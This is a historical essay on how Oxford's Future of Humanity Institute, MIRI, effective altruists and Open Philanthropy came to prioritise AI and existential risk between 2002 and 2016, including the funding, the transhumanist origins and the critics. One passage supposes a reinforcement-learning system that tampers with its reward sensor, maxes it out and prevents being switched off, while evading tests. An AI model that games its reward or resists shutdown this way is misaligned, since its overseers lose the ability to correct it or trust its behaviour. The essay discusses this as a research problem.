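Oxford's donors and LessWrong's readers therefore converged from different starting points. Charity was a rare topic on LessWrong until mid-2010, when a contributor urged readers to give generously and effectively. Later that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours became full-time organisations in 2012, and according to Karnofsky, the term "effective altruism" became prominent only in 2013.

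Some people in Oxford, such as Ord and Beckstead, had worked for both Giving What We Can and FHI. In 2014 Beckstead began studying catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy on contract, before starting a full-time job there in December. The Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI also set up the Global Priorities Project to study how governments should set priorities and deal with unprecedented risks from technology.

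The original case for giving to poor countries made this step easier. People who joined Giving What We Can had usually accepted that a child far away matters as much as a child next door, and that donors should compare causes by how much good each dollar does. If it also doesn't matter when a child is born, Bostrom's calculations about future generations become hard to ignore. A member could still reject them because the probabilities were guesses, as GiveWell did. Career advice also suited existential risk, since a field with no proven programmes and very few researchers may benefit far more from a talented recruit than from a small donation.

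FHI and the effective altruists influenced each other. According to Sandberg, effective altruists encouraged FHI to choose topics by asking how much difference its work would make compared with what would happen without it. This approach favours neglected subjects, because other people will eventually do most of the useful work in a popular one.

Sandberg and Karnofsky both write mainly about leaders and staff. Their accounts don't show how many ordinary members ranked existential risk above poverty by 2014, and a movement's leaders can change their minds well before its donors do.

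### Ranking the catastrophes

Open Philanthropy approached the subject by comparing dangers. Its staff carried out dozens of "shallow investigations", brief studies of whether a cause deserved a closer look. According to Giving What We Can, they started by asking how many people the problem affected and how deeply, what could be done about it, and who else was working on it. Open Philanthropy called these criteria importance, tractability and "crowdedness", later renamed neglectedness.

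*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) used a broader category of risk than Bostrom had. It included any risk that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in rising living standards to extinction. Karnofsky preferred this broader category, saying in a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) that the right answer was to be interested in global catastrophic risks, not existential risks as a separate class.

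Alexander Berger, of GiveWell's staff, first set aside most natural dangers. He argued that if humans had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. He knew that survivors can misjudge such risks, so he also looked at each danger separately.

Asteroids were the easiest risk to assess. An impact large enough that it might cause a global catastrophe happens about once in 700,000 years, or a one in 7,000 chance per century. NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none was due to hit the Earth. The untracked 7 per cent left a risk of about one in 100,000 for the century.

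Volcanoes worried him more. The chance of an eruption that would cause major crop failures was up to 1 per cent per century, but nobody could prevent one, and scientists had limited ability to predict one. Antibiotic resistance was a growing public health problem, but humanity had managed without antibiotics until about 1940. Geomagnetic storms, in which eruptions on the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field and can damage power grids, were the hardest risk to judge. One consultant warned of a global blackout lasting years. In another model, a storm that might come once in 200 years put about a tenth of Americans at risk of losing power for two weeks to two years.

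Berger then considered existing funding. American donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophe on which they spent as much as ten million. That left three leading candidates, which he listed in the order he would have chosen them in June 2014.

| Cause | Why it might matter | Existing funding | Main doubt |
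|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: protection against pandemics and biological weapons | Influenza now, engineered diseases later | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012, little from foundations | What a private donor should pay for |
| Geoengineering: research on cooling the planet, and rules for its use | A fast response to severe climate change, or a cause of conflict if one country acts alone | About $10 million a year worldwide | Research might weaken efforts to cut emissions |
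| AI | Machines might outperform people at nearly all intellectual work within decades | Very little from philanthropists | Most AI researchers seemed unworried |

Berger was inclined to defer to the AI researchers. He kept AI on the list partly because he had not seen any credible researcher explain rigorously, in public, why powerful autonomous machines were not worth worrying about. He thought paying for such an assessment might be valuable even if it showed that the majority was right. He expected AI to get less money than the other two.

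Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying he thought AI was considerably more promising. He accepted that most experts saw little need for preparation, but he wanted to know whether they had good reasons or had never examined the question. He guessed that they hadn't examined it, and if so, he hoped to make AI a priority.

The two men used the same criteria and much the same information. They disagreed mostly about how much weight to give the silence of experts, which no table of importance and crowdedness could settle. Open Philanthropy's staff had begun looking into the question that winter by interviewing senior computer scientists, including Russell.

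### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Meanwhile, companies were spending far more on AI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $500 million, according to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Google did not publish the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge its work. But the founders' request suggests that some of the people trying to build general AI took the theorists' worry seriously.

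Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it.

Instead it became a bestseller. Ough reports that Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who had just started running the start-up investor Y Combinator and would soon co-found OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. These readers were influential but were not AI researchers, and their praise was better evidence of the book's reach than of its accuracy.

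The website Edge.org, which publishes discussions among scientists and writers, hosted a debate, *The Myth of AI*, in which several contributors dismissed the danger. Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats the debate as a fair sample of the case against worrying and finds most of it unconvincing. Many critics discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, and few of them addressed Bostrom's concern about a machine without such feelings that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal.

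Russell argued the other side. He wrote that nobody needed a proof of disaster, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". This low standard may be enough to justify a few researchers studying the question, but a donor choosing between AI and pandemics has to know whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million.

Other critics thought the danger was too distant to work on. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right that some kinds of advanced AI were centuries away. But he could not find a systematic argument for that view, and he knew of many qualified researchers who disagreed.

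### Puerto Rico

When Open Philanthropy's staff heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the future of AI, they paused their own investigation to see what the experts would say. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, attended with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science and one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers. People from FHI also attended.

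Many well-known AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". This goal was broad enough that someone who cared only about the safety of driverless cars could have signed. A longer document on research priorities mentioned superintelligent machines among many other subjects, such as unemployment and autonomous weapons.

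Open Philanthropy recognised this problem and argued that the letter supported its concern either way. If the signatories did want research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without adding any public reservation. That implied the people best placed to examine the danger weren't paying attention to it, which would also be a reason to prepare.

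This reasoning is less circular than it sounds, but it supports only a limited conclusion. People could sign the letter whether or not they believed in the danger, so it is little evidence of how large the danger is. But it is relevant to the question Karnofsky had asked in 2014. If AI researchers had shared a decisive objection to the whole subject, the weeks around the conference would have been a natural time to raise it, and he heard of none.

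Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Applicants could propose work on how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to ensure that a system that meets it has no harmful side effects, or on security, human control, law or economics. The institute received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants.

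The 300 applications suggest that a shortage of funds had been holding back work in this area, although researchers apply for many kinds of money and the applicants did not necessarily all fear superintelligence. Open Philanthropy investigated the programme and decided to add money. The Future of Life Institute used a panel of experts to choose the grants, and Karnofsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined if non-technical staff had been choosing them.

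### The problem with Musk's money

Open Philanthropy (2015) called the Puerto Rico conference "a major update" but still ranked biosecurity first. It reasoned that pandemics were a present danger as well as a future one, and that the same preparations might help against both. It also thought a full-time specialist would have plenty to do, since governments, international bodies and companies all had a part in the work. AI was in the next group, alongside geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that would help against several dangers at once.

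Musk's gift was one reason for the lower ranking. It made AI look more respectable as a cause but also less neglected, and Open Philanthropy could not yet tell which projects would still need money. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him to believe in the cause might have convinced other donors at the same time, so that further donations would do less good.

The 2015 report lets us compare Musk's gift with earlier funding. FHI had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013, or roughly $1 million, and MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. Musk's money was for a three-year programme, so it added about $3.3 million a year on average, more than those two amounts combined. Even so, the field's funding remained tiny compared with what companies were spending to make AI more powerful.

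Steinhardt and Amodei, both machine-learning researchers, advised on the report. Amodei was then working at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu. The work the two recommended was closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's mathematical logic was. They wanted systems that learn goals instead of relying on programmers to write them down, know when their predictions are unreliable, and keep working when conditions change. They also wanted people to be able to understand the systems' decisions.

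Amodei also raised a danger that MIRI and FHI had not made a major focus. If one country expected another to automate its military planning, that fear alone might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also among the hardest to address. Solving Yudkowsky's problem would not remove the risk, because even a perfectly obedient machine could cause it.

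The main doubt in the report was that early efforts might be redundant. If the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away, other people might do all the important work later, when they understood the risks better. Open Philanthropy replied that some risks might arrive sooner and that a research field takes years to build. Some of the work would also be useful in the meantime, because issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons overlapped with the long-term questions.

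### The decision of 2016

In 2015 Open Philanthropy paid Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, to survey everyone working on AI risk. Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon the danger might come. In May 2016 he introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It could be a superintelligence or a collection of narrower systems that greatly speed up science. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent.

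He based this only partly on surveys, because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to long discussions about which technical problems remained unsolved. The advisers he spoke to most were Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another young machine-learning researcher. All three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He admitted that they were not a representative sample of the field and that relying on them was risky.

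Karnofsky applied the three criteria again in a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He rated AI extremely high on importance. He thought the stakes more than justified the work even if it had only a 10 per cent chance of mattering within 20 years. He also judged the risks highly neglected despite the involvement of Musk, who was by then focused mainly on OpenAI, a new research company. Few people at the organisations studying the risks had real experience in machine learning.

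Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had argued that by the time anyone built transformative AI, it would be so different from existing systems that early technical work would be irrelevant. The argument seemed weaker to him once he saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because systems built that soon might well resemble current ones. He had also come across problems that researchers could already work on.

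One of these involves reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind had used it to train a program to play Atari video games, with the score as the reward. Inside a game, the only way to get a high score is to play well. A far more capable system acting in the real world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set it permanently to the maximum, and then stop anyone from switching it off. Tests might not reveal this, because weaker versions of the system would never discover the trick. Yudkowsky had seen the same flaw in the equations of AIXI years earlier, but machine-learning researchers could now study it in the kind of program they were already building.

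Karnofsky looked for people who would tell him he was wrong. His team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25, about three-quarters of them academics on a permanent career track or senior staff at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. But most had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people who were probably sceptical refused to talk. If the team had spoken to the other ten and all had been firm sceptics, the overall impression would have been quite different.

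His case for the decision was milder than the Singularity Institute's. He expected AI to do far more good than harm. He doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, because people would take precautions, but he thought it likely enough to matter given the stakes. He also worried about terrorists or authoritarian governments misusing AI. He thought exaggerated news stories might lead governments to regulate too early, and that his own organisation could make this worse if it was careless.

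Open Philanthropy's commitment was also limited. Few projects were ready for large grants, so for the first year it would mainly spend staff time on meeting researchers and finding out what to fund, and then review the decision. Karnofsky called the commitment a risk worth taking and listed the ways it could go wrong, including the possibility that he and his closest advisers might be in an echo chamber.

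### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) how he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and the longer memo gives the details. Some of his reasons were about arguments, some about AI itself and some about experts.

New arguments about the danger played the smallest part, since he thought *Superintelligence* mostly restated what MIRI had been saying for years. He had, however, misunderstood what some people believed. Most of the MIRI supporters he met before 2012 seemed to argue that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation. When he got to know staff at MIRI and FHI better, he found that they rarely argued this way. They gave positive reasons for thinking that their main scenarios were at least 1 per cent likely, or at least 10 per cent.

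Karnofsky had also become less suspicious of simple arguments with strange conclusions. Reading history, he was struck by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who argued from a few principles for equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality when most people found such ideas repugnant. Karnofsky had expected this style of reasoning to produce many absurd views, but he found hardly any in Bentham's case. He had also looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many seemed to have had little of the step-by-step feedback he used to consider essential.

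This history gave Karnofsky a reason to examine odd arguments more closely, but it is weak support for any particular one. People remember Bentham partly because later generations came to agree with him, and have forgotten many others who reasoned just as boldly and were wrong. Karnofsky considered this objection and thought it did not explain everything, though he admitted that he hadn't kept good records of his reading.

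The new evidence about AI came from deep learning and reinforcement learning. In 2012 he had expected developers to be able to look inside a program and see how it reached its answer, and had thought tools would be easier to build than agents. But deep networks were very hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program to act, might produce a useful agent long before anyone could make an equally useful tool. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove impractical.

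By his own account, what he learned about experts mattered most. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that the experts on AI had strong objections to MIRI's views but weren't bothering to write them down. He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Many points in *Superintelligence* were apparently new to them. After Puerto Rico he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

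To see how much this discovery should change a donor's mind, suppose the donor starts with even odds that the case for AI risk is sound. Suppose also that experts who had studied the case would stay silent one time in ten if it were sound and nine times in ten if it were flawed. Their silence would then lower the donor's estimate that it is sound from 50 to 10 per cent. If the donor then learned that the experts had never studied the case, the estimate would return to 50 per cent, because they would have been silent either way.

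On this reasoning, learning that the experts had not thought about the problem removed a strong reason for doubt without adding a reason for belief. Karnofsky's confidence could rise above its starting level only if experts then examined the case and failed to refute it. Some did so in 2014 and 2015, which gave the case some support. But most of the researchers his team interviewed in 2016 had still not given the question much time, so their lack of objections was only modest evidence.

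He was not entirely consistent about this. He noticed that no AI researcher had answered Bostrom with anything like his own distinction between tools and agents, and took this as a sign that the distinction might not be important. He did have good reason to stop believing that it explained the experts' lack of interest. But if they had hardly considered the subject, their failure to mention his objection was no better evidence against it than their earlier silence had been against MIRI.

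Other changes had made Karnofsky more receptive. MIRI had become better run and more focused since he criticised it in 2012. Open Philanthropy's own studies had led it to several causes that effective altruists already favoured, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare, so he began to treat their enthusiasm as a useful guide. By 2016 he wanted to make grants to help the movement grow, and Beckstead led that work.

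Karnofsky hoped to recognise the next such cause sooner by treating a lack of expert endorsements as weaker evidence against an idea, and by giving more weight to arguments that respected effective altruists took seriously. The first change corrects the mistake he thought he had made about AI. The second is riskier, because a funder that relies more heavily on a community it also funds will find it harder to notice when both are wrong.

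## What explains the early assumptions: arguments, milieu or money?

The community that Karnofsky came to trust had developed most of its main ideas before he had any money to offer it. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and made his argument about astronomical waste in 2003. By then Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would be safe only if someone worked out how to make it safe. Participants tend to say they reached these views by thinking hard about neglected questions. Critics say the views came from transhumanism and a small circle of like-minded people, and others stress the interests of the funders.

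### Neglected questions and academic shelter

According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers looked for important questions that hardly anyone was studying, tried to show that progress was possible, and hoped to hand each subject on once others took it up. In a progress report from April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the institute would concentrate on questions "amenable to analysis" where new insights would most help humanity navigate its future. Sandberg compares FHI's approach to that of the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them.

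Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Funders of academic research prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and FHI's subjects had none of these in 2005. Bostrom therefore tried to spare his staff from teaching and, over time, from much of the pressure to publish.

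Several people reached conclusions that went against their earlier hopes or interests, which is good evidence for this account. Yudkowsky had wanted a superintelligence quickly because he believed it would be good by nature, but he gave up that belief. Ord started from world poverty. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, he was moved by Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give the price of the coat to save a child far away. Around 2010, FHI wound down its work on human enhancement, its most transhumanist subject, although academics and the public were still very interested in it.

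The Singularity Institute was even more sheltered than FHI, with no faculty to satisfy and no need to publish in journals. In 2012 Karnofsky found its arguments vague, and Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism. At FHI, academics from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed its researchers, and its small staff produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. FHI produced *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought clearer and more careful than MIRI's version of the same case. Two organisations are too few to prove much, but they suggest that people working on an unfashionable subject can benefit from not having to justify their choice of subject, provided their arguments still face outside scrutiny.

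The participants' account leaves out how they decided which questions were important. Sandberg himself writes that there are infinitely many potentially important questions. To choose among them, a researcher needs some idea of what a good future would look like, and knowing that a subject is neglected doesn't provide one. Someone who most feared mass suffering, or the loss of most of the world's cultures, could have followed FHI's method and chosen very different questions.

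### The transhumanist inheritance

Transhumanism offered a picture of a good future. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces the wish for new capacities back to the beginnings of our species. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* starts in Britain in the 1920s, with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Both were socialists who wanted scientists to take control of human evolution. Bernal imagined people who would spend their first 60 to 120 years on dancing, poetry and love before surgeons gave them mechanical senses and limbs. In the far future, their descendants would settle the solar system.

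By the 1990s the politics had changed. Max More, a British philosopher who had helped start the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, wanted markets to replace almost every other institution. The Extropians' mailing list formed around the magazine, and the circle included Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. In 1998 Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, partly to include people who weren't libertarians.

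Bell and Taillandier find that some habits of thought survived these changes. Transhumanists expected more from altering human biology than from better institutions, and they gave scientists or entrepreneurs the leading role. This outlook is recognisable on FHI's first website, where the institute promised in October 2005 to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* treats the reduction of existential risk as one strand of transhumanist thought.

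Émile Torres is a former transhumanist who is now one of the field's sharpest critics. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres groups transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. In *TESCREALism*, an interview with R. U. Sirius, Torres says that existential risk originally meant "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization".

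This is an exaggeration. Bostrom's 2002 definition does not mention posthumanity, and it covers an asteroid that kills everyone, even in a world with no interest in enhancement. But three of his four classes of catastrophe referred to a posthuman future that humanity either never reached or spoiled. Bostrom dropped that wording in the 2013 paper but still wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

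Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, quote that passage in their criticism of what they call the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and the view that effects on the far future should usually decide what we do. They argue that few people hold all three. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The figures show that these views were unusual, but not how common they were in Oxford, because neither survey was about people who study existential risk.

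Transhumanism explains which subjects the circle took seriously better than what people concluded about them. Someone who joined the Extropians would have heard a great deal about superintelligence, but could have left either delighted or alarmed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to the Singularity, while Yudkowsky came to fear it. Max More wanted the state to wither away, while Bostrom wanted states to act together against dangerous technology and to override another country's sovereignty if necessary. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) identifies three distinct ideas of the posthuman future in mostly American sources since the 1960s.

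In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence, and at the 2008 Oxford conference the median estimates of the risk of human extinction were the same for both. Yet when Berger drew up his shortlist in 2014, AI was among his leading candidates and nanotechnology was not. Both worries had come from much the same people in the same years, so a donor in 2008 could not have told from their origin alone which would last.

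Beard and Torres also say that the first wave of researchers concentrated on a few technological risks. That is only partly true of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which has chapters on supervolcanoes, asteroids and totalitarian government. They are more convincing when they say that a commitment to transhumanism and total utilitarianism put off many people who might have helped. They add that this does not necessarily make the field's claims false.

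### Who paid, and for what

Sandberg's report gives the main sources of FHI's income.

| Source | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Starting and running the institute |
| The same school | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Research on long-range technological change |
| Amlin, an insurer | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Research on shared errors in insurers' models |
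| Private individuals | £0.76 million | Before 2016 | Donations to the institute |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 | Expansion, though much of it remained unspent |

According to Sandberg, about 60 per cent of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. This breakdown seems to leave out the European Union's funding for enhancement research and the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers received in 2015 from the programme Musk funded. Even so, effective altruism's largest funder did not make a major grant to FHI until 2017, three years after *Superintelligence* was published. Its 2018 grant was about three times the total of the first four rows.

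Bostrom wrote his 2002 and 2003 papers before FHI existed, and the institute's first seven years cost the Martin School an average of less than £190,000 a year. This rules out the simplest explanation based on money, that effective altruist donors paid Oxford philosophers to believe in existential risk.

Funders affected how FHI's staff spent their time, but the work they asked for never became the institute's main cause. The European Union paid for research on cognitive enhancement, which FHI later wound down. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were in danger because they all relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. Sandberg calls that research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI eventually handed it to others at Oxford.

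FHI's university money was also technology money, because Martin had made his fortune in information technology. He gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and FHI received a small part of it. He already thought of this as a "make or break century", so Bostrom didn't have to persuade him that the subject mattered. A donor with other interests might have paid for a different institute, and Bostrom's ideas might have remained a few papers by a postdoctoral researcher.

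The Singularity Institute was more exposed to the wishes of individual donors. Thiel had given between 36 and 50 per cent of the money it raised in the year before Karnofsky interviewed its representatives in 2011. Tallinn was another important supporter.

But it is hard to find the donors' opinions in the institute's theory. Yudkowsky had turned to safety by 2003, the year Skype was launched, so Tallinn's fortune can't have influenced him. Karnofsky thought Thiel mainly wanted faster innovation. If so, Thiel, the institute's largest known donor, was supporting people who feared the innovation he might have been expected to welcome most. The need for donations probably affected the institute's activities more than its theory, because attracting donors took time away from research.

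Money had its largest effect later, by determining which ideas grew. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for work on other global catastrophic risks. Not all of the AI money went to existential risks, but a young researcher could find far more paid work on AI than on the links between famine, war and trade that interested Baum.

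Large funders can also affect what people are willing to say. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear of losing donors' money. This is plausible but hard to test, because unvoiced criticism leaves no record. Cremer and Kemp published their criticisms while working at FHI and the Cambridge centre, so dissent was possible by 2021, but their example doesn't show how many others stayed silent.

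### Where three assumptions came from

Omohundro and Bostrom pictured an advanced AI as an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. This picture came from economics and decision theory, so people didn't have to be transhumanists to find it natural. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the mathematics in a book about games and economic behaviour, and economists used it to model shoppers, firms and investors. AI researchers adopted it too, and Russell's textbook teaches students to design "rational agents", which choose whatever they expect to score best.

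Economists, however, mostly used the model as an approximation. An economist may assume that a firm maximises profit just to predict its prices, and needn't believe that the firm would pursue profit without limit. The early writers on AI took the model much more literally, as a guide to what a powerful machine would do.

They also used maximising expected value as a standard for themselves. An altruist who reasons as Bostrom did tries to maximise expected value, just as his imagined machine does. This may have made such a machine seem more natural to them than to other people, though nobody has shown that it did. The best-known doubts about agents came from Karnofsky, who also distrusted expected-value calculations about charities, and the two may be connected.

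The assumption that one project would decide the future came mainly from the theory of a fast takeoff, in which even a small lead could be decisive. Bostrom called one possible result a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a superintelligence or a world government.

Bell and Taillandier connect the singleton with an older transhumanist wish to escape the quarrels of nation states. Some socialist transhumanists had hoped for a world state, and in Bostrom's version the wise rulers might not be human. The connection is real, but takeoff theory explains more. Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky and was an FHI research associate, yet he expected growth to spread across many firms. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist, criticised plans for a single controlling project as "AI vanguardism". These people had similar backgrounds but differed mainly in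 how fast and how widely they expected AI to advance.

Two other influences probably made the single-project scenario more attractive than the evidence justified. Bostrom himself warned of a "good-story bias", in which dull possibilities seem far-fetched because they would make poor fiction. A machine that conquers the world in a week makes a much better story than years of competition between software companies. The scenario also gave a very small institute a possible role in saving humanity. These influences are reasons to ask for more evidence than a vivid example, though not reasons to think the scenario false.

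The goal of technological maturity has the clearest link to transhumanism. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's 2003 statement that the movement's core value was the opportunity to explore "the transhuman and posthuman realms". When Bostrom revised his classification of existential risks in 2013, he replaced posthumanity with technological maturity.

A utilitarian could adopt part of this goal without any interest in enhancement. The cautious estimate in *Astronomical Waste* is about ordinary biological people, and a galaxy full of them would contain far more happiness than one planet. So there were two ways to conclude that humanity must expand into space, and Bostrom knew both.

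Cremer and Kemp think this goal also affected the field's advice. They observe that writers on existential risk often support banning dangerous experiments with viruses, but tend to recommend research on safe AI instead of a halt to AI development. One explanation is that bans are more feasible in biology. Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument for this, and suspected that the writers wanted advanced AI because the future they hoped for depended on it. In a later version of the paper (2024), they add that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the danger.

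Yudkowsky argued that a ban would not be feasible because computers are everywhere and the ban would have to bind everyone. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that slowing AI would be impossible. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, but he would also have used force, as a last resort, to stop other dangerous technologies. Hope for a technological future may have made a halt to AI less appealing to these writers, but it did not lead them to oppose all restrictions.

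### Bostrom's email

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear it. By his own account, he apologised within a day. In January 2023 he learned that Torres had found the email and was likely to publish it, so he published it himself with a new apology.

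In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation. Ough reports that in August 2023 the university told Bostrom it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

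Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Eugenics and transhumanism are historically connected. Haldane favoured a limited programme of selective breeding, and Bostrom later argued that parents should be free to choose some of their children's genetic traits, with the state subsidising good choices and forbidding harmful ones. This history is relevant to anyone deciding whether to accept a transhumanist idea of a good future.

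The email shows what Bostrom was willing to write at 23, and it suggests that not everyone would have felt welcome on the list. No step in the arguments about whether a superintelligence would pursue a badly chosen goal, or how much would be lost if humanity died out, depends on a claim about race, so the email is not evidence on either question.

### When the origin of an idea matters

Anyone can check the multiplication in *Astronomical Waste* without knowing who did it or who paid for it. But Bostrom relied on judgement for his view that an existential catastrophe was at least 25 per cent likely. Readers who accept that figure are trusting his judgement, so they have good reason to ask what he had read, whom he talked to and what he hoped for.

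They should also ask how many people reached the same view independently. Amlin paid FHI to study a similar problem, in which insurers who share a faulty model are all wrong at once. Suppose the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first, and each of ten people has a 70 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If they judge separately and all agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are 7 to 3.

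The early researchers were somewhere between these extremes. They argued with one another constantly, but they also read the same blogs and went to the same conferences. FHI's employment policy may have made its staff more alike. The institute hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg says this let it take chances on unusual people and keep those who loved the work. It could also have removed people who doubted the work was worth doing.

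A group like this can miss whole fields of knowledge. *Endgame Philosophy* criticises existential-risk scholars for paying little attention to research on genocide, and reports that the academic database JSTOR returns 43,926 results for "genocide" but little more than 100 for "existential risk". These counts don't measure how useful the articles are. But people who study genocide know a lot about how governments organise mass killing and get ordinary officials to take part. That knowledge is relevant to totalitarian rule and deliberate attacks, both subjects of the 2008 book.

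Alternatives from inside the field also had trouble gaining attention. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together, and 24 for *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the 2018 paper on vulnerability and exposure. Bostrom's papers had been out longer, but they still averaged about five times as many citations per paper per year. Citations measure influence, not quality, and even critics of an established definition will cite it.

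The circle questioned its forecasts more readily than its idea of a good future. Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's account of takeoff in 2008, and Karnofsky and Amodei were questioning the institute's research programme by 2011. But in 2021 Cremer and Kemp were still objecting to a definition that counted permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe.
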